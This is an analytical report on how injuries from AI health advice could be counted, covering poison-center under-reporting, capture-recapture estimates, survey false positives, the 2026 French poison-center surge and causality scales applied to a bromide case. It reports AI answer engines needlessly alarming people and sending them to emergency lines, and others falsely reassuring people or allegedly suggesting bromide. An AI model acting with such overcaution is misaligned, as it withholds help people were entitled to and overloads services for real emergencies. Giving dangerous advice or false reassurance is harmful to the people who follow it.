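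A list that misses nearly every death can still be useful if it misses about the same share everywhere. *Using Poison Center Exposure Calls to Predict Methadone Poisoning Deaths* (Dasgupta, Davis and colleagues, 2012) compared poison center calls about methadone, an opioid, with death certificates in 29 states. Only 1.6% of the roughly 4,200 calls ended in a recorded death, while the certificates listed 5,137 deaths. Yet the number of calls explained 77% of the variation in the number of deaths between states. This is partly because states with more people have more of both. Adjusting for population weakened the link, but it remained strong.

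Changes in the number of poison center calls may not match changes in the number of injuries from AI advice. The share of these injuries reported to poison centers will change as people switch from phoning to asking chatbots, and calls can also rise for reasons unrelated to injuries.

Estimates of total injuries based on recorded cases depend heavily on r. In the invented example, centers recorded two cases, and staff asked about AI advice in one case out of 50. Those two cases represent about 250 injuries if centers capture these injuries as well as they capture emergency visits for drug poisoning, but more than 3,000 if they capture them as poorly as they capture deaths.

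### Children taken straight to hospital

Some of the missing calls would have been about children who didn't need a hospital. In 2022, New Jersey emergency departments told the state's poison center about 1,436 children under six with accidental exposures whose families had not called first. Rutgers' *Calling the Poison Center Could Prevent Many ER Visits For Young Kids* describes a study of 348 of these children, chosen at random. Two toxicologists reviewed each case using only what a parent could have said on the phone: the child's age, the suspected substance and a short account of what happened. They judged that 38% of the children definitely did not need emergency care and another 27% probably didn't.

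The study left out children sent to hospital by a doctor, an urgent care center, a 911 dispatcher or an ambulance crew. It also covered only children whose hospitals had consulted the poison center. If doctors tend not to call about a toddler who is obviously fine, the true share of needless visits is probably above 65%.

Johnson and colleagues avoided that problem by starting from the Utah hospital's billing codes. Of 231 patients aged 18 or under, 133 had come without a referral from the poison center. Poison specialists who reviewed the charts would have kept 62 of those 133 (46.6%) at home. Among children under six, the figure was 53 of 94 (56%), closer to the New Jersey result. The judgments weren't clear-cut, since the first two reviewers disagreed about 24 of the 133 patients and a third had to decide.

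The hospital admitted about a third of the children whose families bypassed the center, the same share as among the children the center had sent. At least some of the families who bypassed the center therefore had reason to worry.

These studies also give a baseline for needless alarm. A 1983 study, done before anyone could ask a chatbot, found that 63% of similar visits were unnecessary. A parent who takes a healthy toddler to hospital on a chatbot's advice might have gone anyway, so a count of needless visits after AI advice would show very little without a comparison group of parents who didn't ask a chatbot.

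### What drug-safety reporting misses

Drug regulators also depend on voluntary reports from doctors, pharmacists and patients who suspect that a medicine has caused harm. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies that measured the share of reactions these systems missed. The median share was 94%, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%. One report could therefore represent anywhere from about six reactions to 50. In studies of particular serious reactions to particular drugs, the median was still 85%.

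Later work makes a single correction factor look even less plausible. *Empirical Estimation of Under-Reporting in the U.S. Food and Drug Administration Adverse Event Reporting System* (Alatawi and Hansen, 2017) found that the share of cases reported varied enormously by drug and by reaction. *Determinants of Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Lopez-Gonzalez, Herdeiro and Figueiras, 2009) found that a common reason health professionals don't report is the belief that only severe reactions need reporting.

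Injuries from AI advice will probably go unreported even more often than drug reactions. A doctor who reports a drug reaction has to suspect the drug, which is usually on the patient's chart. To report an injury from AI advice, the doctor must first learn that there was any advice.

### Estimating the cases on neither list

Comparing a short list of cases with a longer one understates how many the short list misses if the longer list is also incomplete. Capture-recapture can estimate how many cases are on neither list. Ecologists use it to count fish. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then check what share of a second catch is marked. For injuries, the two catches are two lists of cases, and a marked fish in the second catch corresponds to a person on both lists.

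The Chapman formula gives the estimated total:

**N = (n1 + 1)(n2 + 1) / (m + 1) − 1**

Here n1 is the number of cases on the first list, n2 the number on the second, and m the number on both. Suppose a hospital list has 120 injured people, a poison center list has 80, and 20 people are on both. The hospital list includes 20 of the center's 80 cases, or a quarter. If it also includes a quarter of all cases, there must be about 480. That simple calculation tends to come out too high when there are few matches, and Chapman's added ones correct for this:

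**N = (121 × 81) / 21 − 1 ≈ 466**

The two lists contain 180 different people, so the formula implies that about 286 injured people are on neither, for a total of about 466. This estimate is rough because there are only 20 matches, and the usual 95% interval for the total runs from about 313 to 618.

The formula assumes that being on one list doesn't change a person's chance of being on the other. That is doubtful for hospital and poison center lists, because hospitals phone the centers about their patients. Those calls put extra people on both lists, which makes the estimate too low.

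AI advice can break the assumption in either direction. Suppose 480 people are injured, so the estimate of 466 is about right. An AI answer engine then starts ending its answers with a suggestion to call the poison center, and 40 more of those 480 people call. If they would otherwise have stayed at home, and the center tells them to stay there, they are added only to the center's list. If they were going to hospital anyway, they end up on both lists.

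| Who makes the 40 extra calls | Hospital list | Poison center list | On both | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 120 | 80 | 20 | 466 |
| People who stay at home | 120 | 120 | 20 | 696 |
| People who go to hospital anyway | 120 | 120 | 60 | 239 |

The same sentence in a chatbot's answer could make injuries appear to rise or fall by half. False reassurance is worse for the two-list method because it keeps people off both lists. If another 300 people are injured and don't seek help after a chatbot tells them not to worry, the estimate stays at 466 while the true number is 780. A third list can help statisticians detect some kinds of dependence between the first two, but it can't reveal people who had almost no chance of being on any list.

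Matching records from different sources is also difficult. RADARS System's *Matching Poison Center Deaths with Death Certificate Data* (2018) describes an attempt to match six deaths in Colorado poison center records to the state's death certificates. Two toxicologists could match only two of the deaths with confidence. The other four had possible matches, but some certificates gave causes as vague as "multiple drug intoxication". With two matches instead of six, the Chapman estimate of total deaths would be more than twice as high.

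These errors can bias an estimate in opposite directions. Vlahov and colleagues found 7,050 poisoning deaths in New York City's vital statistics and 414 in poison center records, with 321 in both. The formula gives about 9,100 deaths, nearly 2,000 of them on neither list. That estimate would be too high if the researchers missed some true matches, and too low if a call to the poison center made the medical examiner more likely to recognize a poisoning. We can't tell from the counts alone which error is larger.

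### Why AI advice drops out of the record

Even a complete list of poisonings would leave out most of the AI advice behind them. A woman who has taken too much of a medicine will tell the doctor what she took and when, because her treatment depends on it. Where she got the idea doesn't affect her treatment, so the doctor has little reason to ask, and she may be embarrassed to mention it.

Doctors are probably more curious when a patient has done something strange. Drummond recounts three such cases: a man in Japan who ate wild mushrooms that an AI had called edible, the man who took sodium bromide, and a 19-year-old in California who died after combining kratom with the sedative Xanax. Doctors are less likely to ask about a chatbot when a patient has taken a double dose of blood-pressure medication. The known cases therefore probably include too many bizarre mistakes and too few ordinary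 ones.

Harm from delayed care is the hardest to find because it looks like ordinary illness. If a patient mistakes a heart attack for heartburn on a chatbot's advice, a poison center won't hear about it, since no poison was involved. Poison centers also won't hear about delayed care for asthma, burns or infections. For much of the first-aid advice that AI answer engines give, r is close to zero at a poison center, however carefully its staff ask about chatbots.

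### Surveys and the people who drank bleach

A survey can reach people who never called anyone, and it can ask directly about AI advice. But when a survey finds far more cases than the records contain, it isn't obvious which is wrong. In *Undereporting of acute pesticide poisoning in Tanzania*, Lekei, Ngowi and London (2016) searched hospital records for 112 farmers who said they had gone to hospital with pesticide poisoning, and could trace only five. The hospitals may have kept poor records, or some of the farmers may have misremembered.

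When a survey asks about rare events, false reports can outnumber true ones. In May 2020, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) surveyed Americans about what they were doing to avoid COVID-19. It used an online opt-in panel, whose members sign up to take surveys. In the survey, 39% reported at least one cleaning practice that the CDC did not recommend. About 4% said they had drunk or gargled diluted bleach, and about 4% said the same for each of soapy water and household cleaner.

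Four percent of roughly 250 million American adults is ten million people. Poison centers received 28,158 calls about disinfectants from January to March 2020, compared with 25,021 in the same months of 2019, and half the calls were about children under five. The survey asked about April, which these counts don't cover, and someone who gargles soapy water may feel fine and never call. Still, a rise of about 3,000 calls is hard to reconcile with ten million people drinking or gargling bleach.

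Litman, Rosen and colleagues (2023) repeated the survey in *Did people really drink bleach to prevent COVID-19?*, using the same questions and panel provider. They surveyed 600 people in June 2020 and 688 in late July, and added checks for careless and joking respondents. One check asked people to pick the word most closely related to another. Others asked about things that couldn't be true. In the first sample, 5.8% said they had suffered a fatal heart attack, and 11.9% claimed to know the meaning of "wuttlet", a word the researchers had made up.

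Before the researchers removed anyone, their results nearly matched the CDC's, including 4% answering yes to each of the three drinking questions. But 23% of the first sample and 33% of the second failed at least one check. In the first sample, 37.9% of those who failed reported drinking or gargling at least one of the products, compared with 1.3% (about six people) of those who passed.

In the second sample, 12 of the 473 people who had passed the checks for attention and impossible claims said that they had swallowed or gargled a cleaning product. When the researchers asked whether they had really meant to say yes, only three confirmed it, and two of those said it had been an accident. The third claimed to be 20 years old, have four children and weigh 1,900 pounds, and typed "YXgyvuguhih" when asked to describe what had happened.

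Litman and colleagues conclude that problematic respondents account for the whole 4%. The second sample supports this well, but the first is weaker evidence because nobody questioned the six careful respondents who said yes. The researchers also followed up only on people who said they had drunk a cleaner, so they could not catch anyone who had drunk one but said they hadn't. Several of the researchers work for CloudResearch, which sells a tool for screening survey respondents. These problems don't make the CDC's figure reliable, since most of the people in the second sample who said they had drunk a cleaner failed basic checks or took back their answers.

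The replication found nobody who drank bleach among about 460 people, but that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.65%, or more than a million and a half adults. Litman and colleagues say that some people may have drunk it, but too few for a national survey to detect.

The rule for rare events is that **false yes answers must be much rarer than the event itself**. If p is the true share of people with an injury and f is the share of everyone else who wrongly say yes, then, assuming that all the injured people answer correctly:

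**Share who say yes = p + (1 − p) × f**

If AI advice has injured one adult in 1,000, and 1% of the others wrongly report such an injury, a survey of 10,000 people would record about 110 injuries, of which 10 would be real. A survey of a million people would have the same proportion of false cases, because a larger sample reduces chance error but not the rate of false answers.

Researchers who survey people about harm from AI advice have to check each yes answer. In a US study of adolescents, interviewers followed up 253 who had reported using an artificial limb for more than a year and could confirm only two. Researchers could ask anyone who reports an injury from AI advice to describe it and, ideally, to show the saved conversation.

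Careless respondents can also create a false link between advice and injury, because people who answer yes to everything will report both following a chatbot's advice and getting hurt. In Litman and colleagues' first sample, dangerous cleaning practices explained 27.2% of the variation in health symptoms among people who failed the checks, but only 3.5% among those who passed. A survey without such checks could find more injuries among chatbot users even if the advice harmed nobody.

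Checking the yes answers still misses people who don't know that AI advice hurt them. A man whose chatbot told him to sleep off a doubled dose may believe that the advice was good and he was unlucky, in which case he will answer no and still pass every attention check.

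## What a surge in calls does and does not show: France in 2026

Since the summer of 2026, French poison centers have received a surge of calls, many from people an AI answer engine had frightened about something harmless. These calls can raise the number of recorded cases even if the number of poisonings stays the same, which is the opposite problem from missing cases.

### The calls since July

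The most detailed account is Noovo Info's *«Manger du moisi, c’est grave?»* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP. Jérôme Langrand, who directs the Paris center, told AFP that the surge began on July 23, when Google launched AI Overviews in France. (Cedar News' *L’IA me dit qu’il y a du cyanure dans un trognon* (2026) puts the launch a day earlier.) In July and August, calls rose by 78% in Marseille, 51% in Bordeaux, 33% in Lyon and 22% in Toulouse. In Paris the increase has at times passed 100%. By late November, Katharina von Fabeck, who directs the Marseille center, was reporting a rise of 140%.

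Callers ask whether they can eat a yogurt that expired 24 hours ago, or a salad that had a slug in it. *ChatGPT напугал, Google перестраховался, врачи не справляются. ИИ перегрузил токсикологические центры Франции* (Antipov, 2026) describes a French television report in which a trainee doctor described a typical caller, who finds an insect in a cabbage, removes it, washes, cooks and eats the cabbage, and then phones. According to Langrand, some callers apologize for bothering the center about something that seems minor to them, but explain that the AI scared them and gave them the number.

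The July and August figures probably understate the change, because only 40 of the 62 days in those months came after AI Overviews launched. If calls were normal until July 23, Marseille's 78% rise over the two months means that calls there rose by about 121% after the launch. The same calculation gives about 79% for Bordeaux, 51% for Lyon and 34% for Toulouse. Marseille's later figure of 140% is only slightly higher than this estimate, so the situation may have worsened less during the autumn than it appears from the published figures.

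Korvaul (2026), in *Pourquoi les centres antipoison sont submergés d'appels depuis plusieurs mois ?*, reports that Toulouse now gets 250 to 300 calls a day, compared with about 100 normally. That is a rise of at least 150%, far above the city's 22% rise for the summer. Calls may have kept climbing, or the two figures may measure different things. Korvaul also treats Marseille's 140% as a daily peak, and Antipov gives an average there of 200 calls a day, twice the level before July.

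All these numbers come from the centers, as reported by journalists. None of the reports includes an official national count or a comment from Google, and AFP's figures cover only five of France's eight centers. French poison center doctors wrote to Google, Mistral AI and the makers of ChatGPT and Claude asking for better answers, but had received no reply when AFP published its report on November 26.

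A nationwide launch also doesn't explain why the summer rise was more than three times as large in Marseille as in Toulouse. AI answers may often give Marseille's number to people who live elsewhere. If so, some of Marseille's extra calls would previously have gone to other centers, and its rise would overstate the national one. Adding up the calls to all eight centers would show whether it does. The data should exist, since the centers record their cases in a shared system, according to *Toxicovigilance Rapport d’activité 2025* (2026) from Anses, the French agency for food, environmental and workplace safety.

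### How much of the rise is due to AI

Langrand says that at least half of callers mention having consulted Google, ChatGPT or something similar. This seems to fit the size of the surge very well. If a center's daily calls rose from 100 to 200, half of the callers would be 100 people, the same as the number of extra calls.

The match is weaker evidence than it looks. Before July, some worried people already searched Google and then phoned a poison center, and they too would have counted as having "consulted Google." Suppose 30 of the original 100 daily callers had searched first, and 100 of 200 do now. Callers who searched would then account for 70 of the 100 extra calls, and the other 30 would need another explanation. Nobody has published the pre-launch share of callers who had searched Google, so the true split is unknown.

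The timing is better evidence. ChatGPT had been popular for years by 2026, so its growing use should have produced a gradual rise in calls. A sudden jump at several centers in the same week suggests a single cause. The arrival of Google's AI Overviews is an obvious candidate, since they appear at the top of ordinary search results and also reach people who never decided to ask an AI anything.

Korvaul attributes the needless alarm to companies protecting themselves from lawsuits, since a model that sends everyone to an emergency line can't be blamed for a death. That is plausible, but Korvaul gives no evidence about how any company trained or instructed its model.

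### Changes in the tendency to call

AI answers that recommend calling a poison center add calls from people who have no injury and raise r, the share of real injuries that reach a recording system. Both effects increase the number of recorded cases without any increase in poisonings.

This matters when estimating injuries from recorded cases. In the invented example with 1,000 injuries and two recorded cases, r was one in ten. If AI referrals doubled r to one in five, centers would record four cases on average. A researcher who still used the old value of r would estimate 2,000 injuries and wrongly conclude that harm had doubled.

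People can also become less likely to call. 1001rss' *The public health win hiding in plain sight* notes that contacts with US poison centers have declined since the 2010s, probably because people find information online, while the average case has become more severe. We would expect this if people with mild problems stopped calling and people with serious ones didn't. That change in who calls would make poisoning look less common from the totals alone and more dangerous from the average severity.

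AI answer engines could prompt some calls and prevent others, by needlessly alarming people who have eaten expired yogurt and falsely reassuring some people who have taken something dangerous. The total could stay level while the center heard about fewer of the dangerous cases.

### The cost of harmless calls

Needless alarm rarely causes injuries that can be counted, but in France it has made callers wait longer. According to von Fabeck, the Marseille center gets 40 calls an hour between 6:30 and 10 p.m., and the phone rings constantly through the night, when one person is on duty. The center has a single line, which emergency and intensive care doctors also use when a patient in a coma urgently needs an antidote. Waits used to be short, and von Fabeck warns that the longer ones could have serious consequences for patients whose lives are in danger, although AFP doesn't report a case of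 this.

Each call also takes time to code and send to the national system. If a call and its paperwork took five minutes, 40 calls an hour would take 200 minutes of work, enough to keep more than three people busy without a break.

Waiting times rise faster than the number of calls. In an invented example, one nurse works alone and each call takes five minutes on average. In the simplest queueing model, where calls arrive at random and vary in length, the average wait is 2.5 minutes at four calls an hour and 10 minutes at eight. Unless the center can sort calls before answering them, a doctor with a dying patient waits behind the person with the slug.

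The surge has also strained staff. The Paris center brought in pharmacy and medical students to help, but two doctors have quit. In Marseille, colleagues work two or three long shifts a week and can't recover between them, and von Fabeck says some are thinking of leaving. On October 14 the association of French poison centers asked the health ministry for an extra €2 million a year. The ministry told AFP it was studying solutions. That sum is the closest available figure for what the surge costs, but it is a request rather than a measured cost, and it would also pay for answering useful calls.

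If French centers log waiting times and abandoned calls, they could directly measure the harm to other callers by comparing how long people waited and how many gave up in the weeks before and after July 23. A poisoned person who hangs up may never enter the records, so a surge of harmless calls could also make serious poisonings look rarer.

Some of these calls are still useful. A frightened parent may otherwise have gone to an emergency department, so the call may save hospital staff time. Antipov reports that the doctors don't want to discourage calls for fear of missing a real poisoning.

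A recorded greeting under discussion in France would ask people without symptoms to call back during office hours. This would cut the queue, but callers without symptoms may still need help. A person who has taken too much paracetamol can feel well for many hours while the liver is being damaged. The calls AFP observed in Paris included one about an overdose of Doliprane, a French brand of paracetamol.

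### Belgium and other countries

Belgium's poison center noticed calls prompted by AI before the French surge. Centre Antipoisons' *Rapport annuel 2025* (2026) calls them "notable." Some callers had received a very relevant referral, some were in situations with no risk of poisoning, and some wanted an expert to confirm something they had read about poisoning on an AI platform. The center gives no counts for these groups, so the report is good evidence that useful referrals exist but does not show how common they are.

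However many of these calls there were, they didn't produce a surge as large as France's. Belgian calls about exposures reached a record 58,845 in 2025, but that was only 1.33% more than in 2024. Five days of doubled calls would have produced the entire increase. Requests for information, which would naturally include questions such as "can I eat this?", were relatively low at 5,930.

The food figures support the same conclusion. Belgian calls about food rose by 2.16% to 5,098, but that total includes dietary supplements, for which calls rose by 22.2% to 1,570. Without supplements, food calls fell by about 5%. They should have risen if AI answers had been frightening large numbers of Belgians about foods such as yogurt and salad.

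The Belgian report doesn't give the date AI Overviews arrived in Belgium or identify which AI products callers had used, so we can't assume that Belgium shows what would have happened in France without the feature. If Belgians already had AI Overviews for much of 2025, the lack of a surge in calls there is evidence against the French explanation, or at least suggests that the Belgian and French versions gave different answers. If they didn't, the lack of a surge is what we would expect if the French explanation were right. The launch language also matters, because an English-only feature would have reached few worried parents in Brussels or Antwerp.

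The Belgian center also attributes the fall in information requests to the success of its website, social media and press work. Centre Antipoisons' *Rapport annuel 2024* (2025) had said that the center's mission would truly succeed only when calls declined, because that could mean fewer accidents. But calls would also decline if people asked a chatbot instead. Von Fabeck says the Belgians have since changed their website, and that it is too early to know whether this has worked.

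Growth at poison centers in other countries gives an idea of what is normal. The Swiss center received nearly 43,000 requests in 2024, a record and almost 4% more than the year before, according to Tox Info Suisse's *Rapport annuel 2024*. The Belgian center answered more than 61,000 calls in 2022, according to Centre Antipoisons' *Rapport annuel 2022* (2025), and had 64,775 contacts in 2025, which is growth of about 2% a year. Increases of 22% to 78% within one summer are far too large for ordinary growth to explain.

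### Interrupted time series

A researcher could properly estimate the effect of the launch with an interrupted time series. This method uses data from before an event to predict what would have happened without it, then compares that prediction with what did happen. It needs several years of regular counts, such as weekly calls to all eight French centers.

The first step is to describe calls in the weeks before the launch by their level (how many a typical week brings), trend (how fast they grow from year to year) and season. Season matters a great deal for poisonings. Anses reports that French calls about bee stings run from April to August, wasp stings from June to September and hornet stings from July to October. It monitors mushroom poisonings, which are also seasonal, from July to December. The launch in late July therefore came when several kinds of calls normally change anyway.

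The next step is to extend the pattern past the launch date. Suppose, also with invented numbers, that a center took 700 calls in an average week last year, calls grow by 2% a year, and late September usually runs 10% above average. The prediction for a week in late September this year is 700 × 1.02 × 1.10, or about 785 calls. If the center actually gets 1,300, that is 66% above the prediction. Someone who compared 1,300 with last year's average week would report a rise of 86%.

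In practice, researchers fit all the weeks together, with extra terms for the launch:

**log(expected calls) = level + trend × t + season + jump × L + bend × L × (t − T)**

- **t** is the number of the week, and **T** is the week of the launch.
- **L** is 0 before the launch and 1 afterwards, so the last two terms disappear for the earlier weeks.
- **jump** is the immediate change at the launch.
- **bend** is the change in the trend afterwards. It is positive if calls keep climbing and negative if people get used to the new answers and stop phoning.

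The logarithm makes the effects proportional, so a busy center and a small one can have the same percentage rise. A jump of 0.69 means calls doubled.

The model also has to estimate how uncertain the jump is. Neighboring weeks tend to be similar, since a wet autumn brings mushrooms for a month or more, so a model that treats each week as independent will give too narrow a margin of error. One useful check is to rerun the model with the launch date set a year earlier. If it finds a jump there too, it is attributing ordinary summer variation to AI.

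Even a clear jump in calls shows only that something changed around the launch. A heat wave or a food scare in the same week could cause the same jump. News reports about the surge could also change how often people call, so the weeks after late November are harder to interpret than those in August.

A comparison region helps separate the effect of AI Overviews from the effect of events in both places. French-speaking Belgium and Switzerland share a language and many products with France. If AI Overviews reached one of them months earlier or later, its calls during the French launch would help show how much of the French change had other causes. If French calls doubled while calls in the comparison region rose by 5%, the estimated effect of the launch would be a rise of about 90% (2.00 ÷ 1.05 ≈ 1.90). The test would be stronger if the comparison region's calls also jumped at its own launch,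 because coincidence would be less likely to explain both jumps.

### More calling or more poisoning

An interrupted time series of total calls can't show whether more people are being hurt. To find out, researchers have to run the same model on counts that depend less on how readily people phone. In the invented example below, total calls double in the ten weeks after a launch. The second column gives the prediction from earlier years, and the other two show different reasons for the doubling.

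| Ten weeks after the launch | Predicted | If people only call more | If poisonings double |
|---|---|---|---|
| All calls | 10,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Callers with no symptoms | 7,000 | 16,700 | 14,000 |
| Callers with minor symptoms | 2,400 | 2,700 | 4,800 |
| Moderate or severe outcomes | 600 | 600 | 1,200 |
| Hospital admissions for poisoning | 2,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 |

If people call more but poisonings don't increase, the share of callers without symptoms rises from 70% to 83.5%. Moderate and severe outcomes stay at 600 but fall from 6% to 3% of all calls, which could make poisonings look milder even though just as many people were seriously hurt. If poisonings double, every row doubles and the percentages don't change. The number of serious cases is therefore much more useful here than their share of calls.

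Some harm can occur even when the count stays flat. Because of chance variation, 600 recorded cases are compatible with an underlying average of about 553 to 650. AI advice could therefore have caused up to 50 more serious poisonings in those ten weeks without a detectable rise, which would be many injuries from one product, though few compared with the 10,000 extra calls.

French centers have the information for this test. ANSM (2026), the French medicines agency, describes a methadone study that started with 766 records from the national poisoning database. The researchers excluded 450, including duplicates, malicious calls and cases without exposure. Of the remaining 316 cases, 170 involved no effects or mild ones, and 146 were more serious. Applying the same exclusions and severity grades to cases before and after July 23 would be far more informative than the daily number of calls.

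Severe cases in the centers' own records are an imperfect measure of harm, though. An AI referral might persuade someone with a serious poisoning to call when they would otherwise have gone straight to hospital, which raises the count without any increase in harm. A blocked line can keep severe cases out of the records. Hospital admissions avoid both problems because a patient can be admitted whether or not anyone called a poison center. Emergency visits are less reliable because an AI answer may send healthy people there too, whereas admission normally requires a doctor to decide that the patient needs to stay.

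An Anses study of insect stings shows how such a comparison can work. Between 2014 and 2023, French poison centers recorded 6,022 calls about bee, wasp and hornet stings, while emergency departments recorded 179,141 visits, about 30 for every call. Using several sources, the study found no overall rise or fall in stings and only a slight increase in hospital admissions. If calls about stings had doubled while these other counts stayed level, the obvious explanation would have been a change in who calls poison centers.

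The same study shows why the choice of source matters. About 2% of the emergency visits (around 3,600 people) led to a hospital stay, yet the study reports 18,213 hospital stays for stings over the same ten years. A researcher who used one source before the launch of AI Overviews and the other afterwards could find a fivefold change in serious injuries even if the real number had stayed the same.

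## Judging whether AI advice caused a particular injury

Hospital admission counts can show that poisonings rose after a product launch, but not whether AI advice hurt a particular patient. Doctors tried to judge this for a man who had replaced his table salt with sodium bromide. They proved that bromide had poisoned him, but they never found out what ChatGPT had told him.

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old with no psychiatric history who came to an emergency department because he thought his neighbor was poisoning him. At first he reported taking no medicines or supplements. A blood test gave a very high chloride reading, which was misleading because bromide can register as chloride in the hospital's test. After consulting poison specialists, the doctors concluded that bromism, or bromide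 poisoning, was the most likely explanation. Within a day he was hallucinating and had tried to escape, and he was placed under an involuntary psychiatric hold. His bromide level was 1,700 milligrams per liter, more than 230 times the top of the normal range.

The patient explained what he had done only as he got better. He had read about the harms of table salt and was surprised to find advice only on cutting down sodium. Having studied nutrition in college, he decided to experiment on himself by cutting out chloride. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it in place of salt for three months. He recovered over a three-week hospital stay and was still well two weeks after he went home.

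Psychiatric Times (2025) reports that the laboratory results didn't point to bromism until the doctors knew about his long exposure. But in the case report, which is the better source, the doctors suspected bromism before they knew about the exposure. The order matters for counting such cases, because the doctors could have treated him successfully without learning that a chatbot was involved. If the poison specialists made a record during that first consultation, it could not have mentioned ChatGPT.

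The doctors never saw the patient's conversation with ChatGPT, but inferred from the dates that he had used version 3.5 or 4.0. They reported that he had read that bromide can replace chloride, "though likely for other purposes, such as cleaning." When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what chloride can be replaced with, the answer included bromide and a note that context matters, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know.

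The doctors' test showed that the model could name bromide in reply to a short question, but it could not show that the man had asked that question or that ChatGPT had recommended bromide as something to eat. Later accounts confuse the test with what happened to the man. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1166* describes ChatGPT as "allegedly" suggesting bromide to him "without safety warnings", but that last detail comes from the doctors' test. The case report has no record of whether he saw a warning.

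### Five questions

Attribution is easier to discuss as five separate questions, because the evidence for each comes from a different place.

| Question | Evidence in the bromide case |
|---|---|
| What did the person ask? | None |
| What did the AI answer engine reply? | The man's memory, which the doctors' test makes more plausible |
| Did the person act on the reply? | He bought bromide after the conversation and used it for three months |
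| Did the act cause the injury? | An extreme bromide level, typical symptoms, and recovery once he stopped |
| What would have happened otherwise? | He already wanted to cut out chloride, but his reading had turned up only advice about sodium |

Medicine can answer the fourth question well, but it is poorly equipped to answer the others. The answer to the fifth, the counterfactual, is unclear even in this case. His own reading had turned up nothing, which suggests that ChatGPT gave him an idea he would not otherwise have had. But he was determined enough to distill his own water, so he might have kept looking until he found the same idea on a chemistry website.

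Small doubts add up across the questions. Suppose a reviewer is 90% sure that the engine gave a wrong answer, 90% sure that, if so, the patient acted on it, and 90% sure of each of the last two links, given the earlier ones. The reviewer should then be only about 66% sure that the advice caused the injury (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

### The WHO-UMC categories

Drug-safety reviewers have a similar problem. Few reactions are specific to one drug, and usually no test can show whether a drug caused a particular reaction. Many reviewers use the World Health Organization-Uppsala Monitoring Centre (WHO-UMC) system, which sorts cases into six categories.

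| Category | Main criteria |
|---|---|
| Certain | Plausible timing; no other disease or drug explains the event; stopping the drug had the expected effect; the event is a specific, recognized reaction; restarting the drug brought it back, if that test is necessary |
| Probable | Reasonable timing; another cause is unlikely; the patient's response to stopping was reasonable |
| Possible | Reasonable timing, but a disease or another drug could also explain the event |
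| Unlikely | Timing makes a link improbable, and there are other plausible explanations |
| Conditional | More data are needed, or reviewers are still examining them |
| Unassessable | The information is insufficient or contradictory, and nobody can supplement it |

A reviewer starts with the category that seems right, usually "possible" or "probable", and checks the case against its criteria. The reviewer then tries the next category up if the evidence looks stronger than those criteria require, or the next one down if it looks weaker.

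Two of the criteria are fairly easy to apply to advice. The person must have read the answer before acting on it, and the reviewer must consider other sources of the idea, such as a relative or a web page. The "conditional" category is also useful, since a patient may still be able to find the conversation on a phone at home.

Stopping and restarting a drug have no clear counterpart for AI advice. When a patient stops a drug, its level in the body falls, and a reaction that fades at the same time probably came from the drug. Rejecting advice does not remove a poison already swallowed. The bromide patient's recovery is good evidence that bromide made him ill, but it does not show where he got the idea to take it. Restarting would mean giving a recovered patient the same wrong answer to see whether he follows it again. That would be unethical, and it would not work, because by then he knows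 the answer is wrong.

Even for drugs, this kind of assessment can't prove a connection or measure how much a drug contributed, according to the WHO-UMC guide, but it can reduce disagreement between reviewers. In *Large Language Models for World Health Organization–Uppsala Monitoring Centre Drug–Adverse Event Causality*, experts applied the categories to 337 pairings of a drug with an event. Their agreement reached a kappa of 0.762, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. These experts had first practiced together to align their interpretations, and they worked from case files in a standard format, so reviewers with messier files would probably agree less.

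### The Naranjo score

Naranjo and colleagues at the University of Toronto published a more mechanical method in 1981. A reviewer answers ten questions and adds up the points. A total of 9 or more is rated definite, 5 to 8 probable, 1 to 4 possible, and 0 or less doubtful. An answer of "Do not know" always scores 0. The questions and points below come from LiverTox, a US government reference on liver injury from drugs. The last column is a suggested counterpart for AI advice.

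| Question about the drug | Yes | No | Counterpart for AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are there earlier conclusive reports of this reaction? | +1 | 0 | Other people got the same wrong answer |
| Did the reaction come after the drug? | +2 | −1 | The person acted after reading the answer |
| Did it improve when the patient stopped the drug or took a specific antidote? | +1 | 0 | None |
| Did it return when the patient took the drug again? | +2 | −1 | None |
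| Could something else have caused it? | −1 | +2 | The person could have got the idea elsewhere |
| Did it return with a placebo? | −1 | +1 | None for a single person |
| Was the drug at a toxic level in the body? | +1 | 0 | The chat log contains the wrong answer |
| Did the reaction vary with the dose? | +1 | 0 | None |
| Did the patient have a similar reaction before? | +1 | 0 | The person had followed similar AI advice before |
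| Does objective evidence confirm the reaction? | +1 | 0 | A receipt or a witness confirms the act |

The score works fairly well for the link between bromide and illness. The man gets six points for earlier reports, timing, improvement, a toxic level and objective evidence. The question about other causes is harder to answer because he was also short of vitamin B12, which can cause psychosis. Depending on the answer, the total is between 5 and 8, which is rated "probable". Under the instructions, the reviewer can also answer "yes" to the question about restarting the drug if the link is well known and restarting it would be unethical. This adds two points and could make the case "definite".

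The score does not work for judging whether the advice led to the act, because the four questions without a counterpart are worth five of the 13 available points. A perfectly documented case could therefore score at most 8, one short of "definite", even if the chat log contained the wrong answer and the patient had no other source.

The score also performed poorly on liver injuries, which is another reason not to adopt it unchanged. Its developers agreed well when they tried it on 63 cases (kappa 0.64 to 0.71). But when two reviewers in Spain used it on 225 suspected drug-induced liver injuries, they agreed in only 45% of cases (kappa 0.17). They agreed in 72% (kappa 0.71) when they used RUCAM, a scale designed for the liver. LiverTox describes the score as of limited value for liver injuries, partly because it doesn't give weight to the most telling evidence, such as the exact time to onset.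 A score for injuries from AI advice probably also needs questions designed for that purpose.

### Grades of responsibility for a death

US poison centers use a third approach for deaths. Gummin and colleagues define the six grades of responsibility that the review team can choose from:

1. **Undoubtedly responsible:** the evidence establishes beyond reasonable doubt that the substance caused the death.
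2. **Probably responsible:** the evidence suggests that it did, with some reasonable doubt.
3. **Contributory:** the substance would not have killed the patient alone but did so in combination with other factors.
4. **Probably not responsible:** the evidence makes it reasonably probable, though not conclusive, that the substance did not cause the death.
5. **Clearly not responsible:** the evidence establishes this beyond reasonable doubt.
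6. **Unknown:** the evidence is insufficient either way.

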